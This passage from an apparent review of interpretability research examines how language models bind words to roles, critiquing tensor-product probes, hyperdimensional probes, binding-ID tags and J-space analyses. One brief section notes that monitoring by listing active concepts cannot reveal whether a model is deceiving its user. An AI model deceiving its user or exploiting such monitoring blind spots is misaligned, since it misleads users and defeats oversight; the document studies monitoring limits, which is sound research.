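with one learned vector per square and one per colour. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per colour, it read squares with 99% accuracy, the same as the linear probes. It needed 56,582 learned numbers, compared with their 98,304.

Most of that saving requires no shared structure. Adding the same amount to all three scores for a square does not change which is highest, so two directions per square are enough. With states of 512 numbers, those directions take 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 numbers. Lee and colleagues explain that a probe with 64 numbers per square is just the linear probes in another form. Only the reduction from 64 to 52, which saves another 14%, forces squares to share directions.

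They also compressed the linear probes using singular value decomposition. At about the same number of parameters as the tensor-product probe, the compressed probes were only 85% accurate. This comparison favours the tensor-product probe in two ways. It was trained under its restriction, whereas the linear probes were compressed only after training. It could also use 52 × 2 = 104 directions in the state, while the compressed probes had 80.

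The 99% accuracy proves little, as a control experiment shows. Lee and colleagues gave every square-colour pair an independent random vector and represented each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. This code is a lookup table by design, yet a tensor-product probe decoded it with 99% accuracy.

The learned square vectors are more informative. About 60% of their nearest neighbours are adjacent squares on the board, a much higher share than in the controls. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounts for 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% for the random code. Lee and colleagues note that the factors are not unique, so angles between role vectors are not meaningful by themselves. But the same training procedure produced a weaker pattern from the random code, so some of the pattern must come from OthelloGPT. The tensor-product probe makes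 it easier to see how the squares' representations are related than the 192 separate probes, which treat each square independently.

Lee and colleagues also used both kinds of probe to change the colour of one or more squares in OthelloGPT's hidden state, then checked whether the model predicted the legal moves for the new position. Errors were close to zero with either method, and the tensor-product edits had no clear advantage. They chose the strength of the edit separately for each test position, which makes both methods look better. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself uses a TPR.

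### Binding in the probe and binding in the model

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) put the binding into a code of their own and trained a network to translate hidden states into it. They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 numbers, all 1 or −1. For the analogy "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", the target code is

sign(Denmark ⊙ krone + Mexico ⊙ peso)

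where ⊙ multiplies number by number and "sign" restores every entry to 1 or −1. The language model reads the analogy without its last word. If the translation of its state contains Mexico ⊙ peso, multiplying it by the vector for Mexico returns "peso" plus noise.

The probe recovered the missing word 83% of the time, averaged over six language models. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same states had the word among the concepts for their ten most active features 46% of the time, though they learned without labels. A third method, which converts states directly into the model's vocabulary, found no relevant concept in about 30% of cases. The models often failed to predict the word. In nearly half of cases, it was not among Llama 4 Scout's five most likely next words, but the probe still found it in 70% of those cases.

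Bronzini and colleagues infer that the state contains information that the model does not output, but the probe may be supplying that information. The probe has at least 55 million parameters, and its training data contained the same word pairs as the test, in a different sentence format. If the state indicated only "Mexico" and "currency", the probe could have learned to add "peso". The paper's controls, which used shuffled states and unrelated concepts, would not detect such learning, but leaving the pair "Mexico" and "peso" out of the probe's training would.

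The method also does not show that language models bind anything in this way, because the binding is in the code that the method translates hidden states into. That code does not assign roles, since Mexico ⊙ peso and peso ⊙ Mexico are the same vector. The main version translates only from states to codes, so researchers cannot use it to edit a state and see whether the model's answer changes.

In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) looked for binding in GPT-2's weights. They suggest that the attention layers bind and unbind concepts by multiplying concept vectors by matrices, and that the MLP layers detect which concepts are present. To test the idea about MLP layers, they searched for plain sums of word vectors that resembled each unit's input weights. In the first layer, more than 80% of units had input weights with a cosine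 similarity of at least 0.5 to such a sum. One sum consisted mostly of first names, and another of words such as "remarked" and "complained".

The similarity needs a baseline because a search over so many words can find a match for almost any target. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 word vectors of 768 numbers each. If they pointed in random directions, the sum of the 40 closest to an arbitrary target would have a similarity of about 0.6 with it. Knittel and colleagues considered only the units most similar to each word, which makes chance matches less likely, but they don't report what their search finds for random targets. The sums also combine words without assigning them roles. The evidence for binding is that the attention matrices consist of nearly orthogonal vectors. This would allow a matrix to act as a role but doesn't show that it does. Knittel and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

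### Binding by adding a tag

Other researchers have studied how language models bind words without assuming TPRs. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts, for example one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose that a model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the state at each name and each country:

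state = f(word) + b(k)

"Alice" and "France" get tags with k = 0, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get tags with k = 1. When asked where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose tag has the same k as Bob's.

To test this, they estimated the average difference between the two tags and used it to swap the tags on the countries. LLaMA 30B then answered as if Alice lived in Thailand's capital and Bob in France's. Its accuracy on the original pairings dropped from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect, swapping both restored the original answers, and random vectors changed almost nothing.

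A tag is simpler than a tensor product. When an item moves from role r1 to role r2, its contribution to a TPR changes by f ⊗ (r2 − r1), which depends on the filler f. With r2 − r1 = (0, 1), the change is [[0, 1], [0, 2]] for "cat" and [[0, 3], [0, 1]] for "dog". With tags, the change is b(1) − b(0) for every word. Feng and Steinhardt used one average difference for all names or all countries, and it worked almost perfectly, so a filler-dependent change was unnecessary for these states.

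Tags alone would fail if the model had to store everything in one vector, because the sum of the four tagged states would be the same whether Alice was paired with France or with Thailand. The scheme works because each word keeps its own state and attention can compare them. Tags may therefore describe the states of individual words, while something like a TPR describes a state that summarises several words, such as the one at a final period. An additive tag also has the form of a TPR, with the word as one filler and the tag as another, but its roles are "content" and "tag" instead of "subject" and "object". A good fit with grammatical roles would not show that the model was matching tags.

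Feng and Steinhardt found these tags in every sufficiently large model from two families, but also found a question-answering task where models used a different mechanism. With longer texts, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine three ways of retrieving a word. Suppose a text lists what people love, and the model has to say what Tim loves:

- The positional mechanism finds Tim's place in the list, say fourth, and retrieves the item from the fourth group.
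- The lexical mechanism looks for the item that belongs with "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, such as "tea", which an earlier layer has already found.

To separate the three mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the last token's state from one text into another, with the texts arranged so that each mechanism would produce a different answer. When the text contained 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. A model that combined all three mechanisms predicted the network's next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. The pattern held in nine language models.

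The positional errors look like crosstalk. When the model chose the wrong group, it usually chose one near the position indicated by the copied state, as one would expect from a tensor-product representation in which neighbouring positions in the middle of the list had overlapping role vectors. But a fitted TPR describes what a state contains and doesn't show how the network retrieves it. The positional and lexical mechanisms correspond to two role schemes for the same word, since "tea" is both the item in the fourth group and the item Tim loves. A state can contain both, and a TPR fitted with either scheme could do well if the two always go together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found out which one the model uses only because they made the two schemes conflict.

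### Concepts without their roles

Knowing which concepts a hidden state contains is often not enough. A sentence about a model deceiving its user involves the same concepts as one about a user deceiving the model, but only the first describes a danger from the model. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin et al., 2026) tests whether a recent method for reading language models can distinguish such sentences. The method associates each word in the vocabulary with a direction in the hidden state that makes the model more likely to output that word, then picks out the few most active directions. The part of the state along these directions, which the method's developers call J-space, accounts for 6–7% of the state's variation but strongly affects the model's output.

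Dawlah and colleagues used sentences such as "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The doctor was treated by the nurse", and varied the order and grammar so that position did not reveal the role. They trained linear probes to tell whether the doctor was the one acting or the one acted upon. These are the accuracies at the end of the sentence, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Part of the state | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
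|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| J-space | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |
| Everything except J-space | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random part of the same size as J-space | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |

Probes can recover who did what almost perfectly from the whole hidden state, but barely from J-space. J-space's small size explains much of the difference, since a random part of the state of the same size does only slightly better. But J-space is supposed to hold the information that matters most for the model's output, and it still represents roles no better than a random part does. More flexible probes, including one that could multiply pairs of numbers and so undo a tensor product, did not help.

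J-space may still play some part in binding. When Dawlah and colleagues removed its ten most active directions at the word itself, Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on who did what fell from 99% to 74%, and removing random directions caused no comparable damage. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to binding. The researchers also tried to change roles by pushing states along fitted directions, but this affected binding no more than their controls did. Their check on whether the edits were strong enough failed in all three models, so this null result is weak evidence.

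A person who monitors a model by listing its active concepts could see "model", "user" and "deceive" without learning who is deceiving whom. A list of sparse-autoencoder features has the same problem unless some features represent a concept in a role, like the ones Zhang and McCoy construct.

The near-perfect scores for probes on the whole state come from testing them on the same word pairs they were trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse or teacher and student, and tested it on a third, accuracy was only 0.59 to 0.64 at the word and about 0.28 at the end of the sentence. The second figure is worse than guessing, which they attribute to how they set up the test.

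Weak transfer is what a TPR would lead one to expect. If the doctor and the nurse exchange roles, the TPR changes by

(f_doctor − f_nurse) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient)

where the agent is the one acting and the patient the one acted upon. For the teacher and the student, the second factor is the same but the first is different. If the two filler differences are at right angles, so are the two products, and a linear probe trained on one pair gets no help with the other. If models simply added a "this is the agent" tag to each word, a probe should transfer well from one pair to another at the word itself. The score of 0.28 remains unexplained, since a TPR predicts an accuracy near 0.50 in that case.

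Unlike ordinary probes, a fitted TPR could combine role vectors learned from one pair with filler vectors learned elsewhere to construct a probe for a pair that no probe had been trained on. Dawlah and colleagues did not fit TPRs, so nobody has yet shown that this works on their sentences.

### Whether the descriptions help people

The most direct test of interpretability would be to have people use the descriptions. Zhang and McCoy, Lee and colleagues, Knittel and colleagues, and Dawlah and colleagues instead scored their methods by accuracy, reconstruction error, similarity or the effects of edits. None tested whether people who saw a filler-role description could predict a network's behaviour, or find its mistakes, better than people who saw something else.

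Bronzini and colleagues come closest to using such a method for diagnosis. They compared the concepts in Llama 3.1's state before and after it answered questions about Wikipedia passages. When the answer was wrong, the similarity between those concepts and the question fell by 8%, compared with 4.8% over all questions, so they suggest that the model had lost track of the question. For this experiment, though, they represented the concepts as a plain sum without binding them to roles, so the diagnosis did not use role information.

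A suitable study would give one group of people a list of active features, a second group the same concepts with their roles, and a third group only the input. Each group would predict how the network responds to new sentences, including pairs that differ only in who did what to whom. The difference in accuracy between the first two groups would measure what the roles add. The third group is necessary because people can already see who did what by reading the sentence, so a description of the network's state is useful only where the network represents those roles differently.
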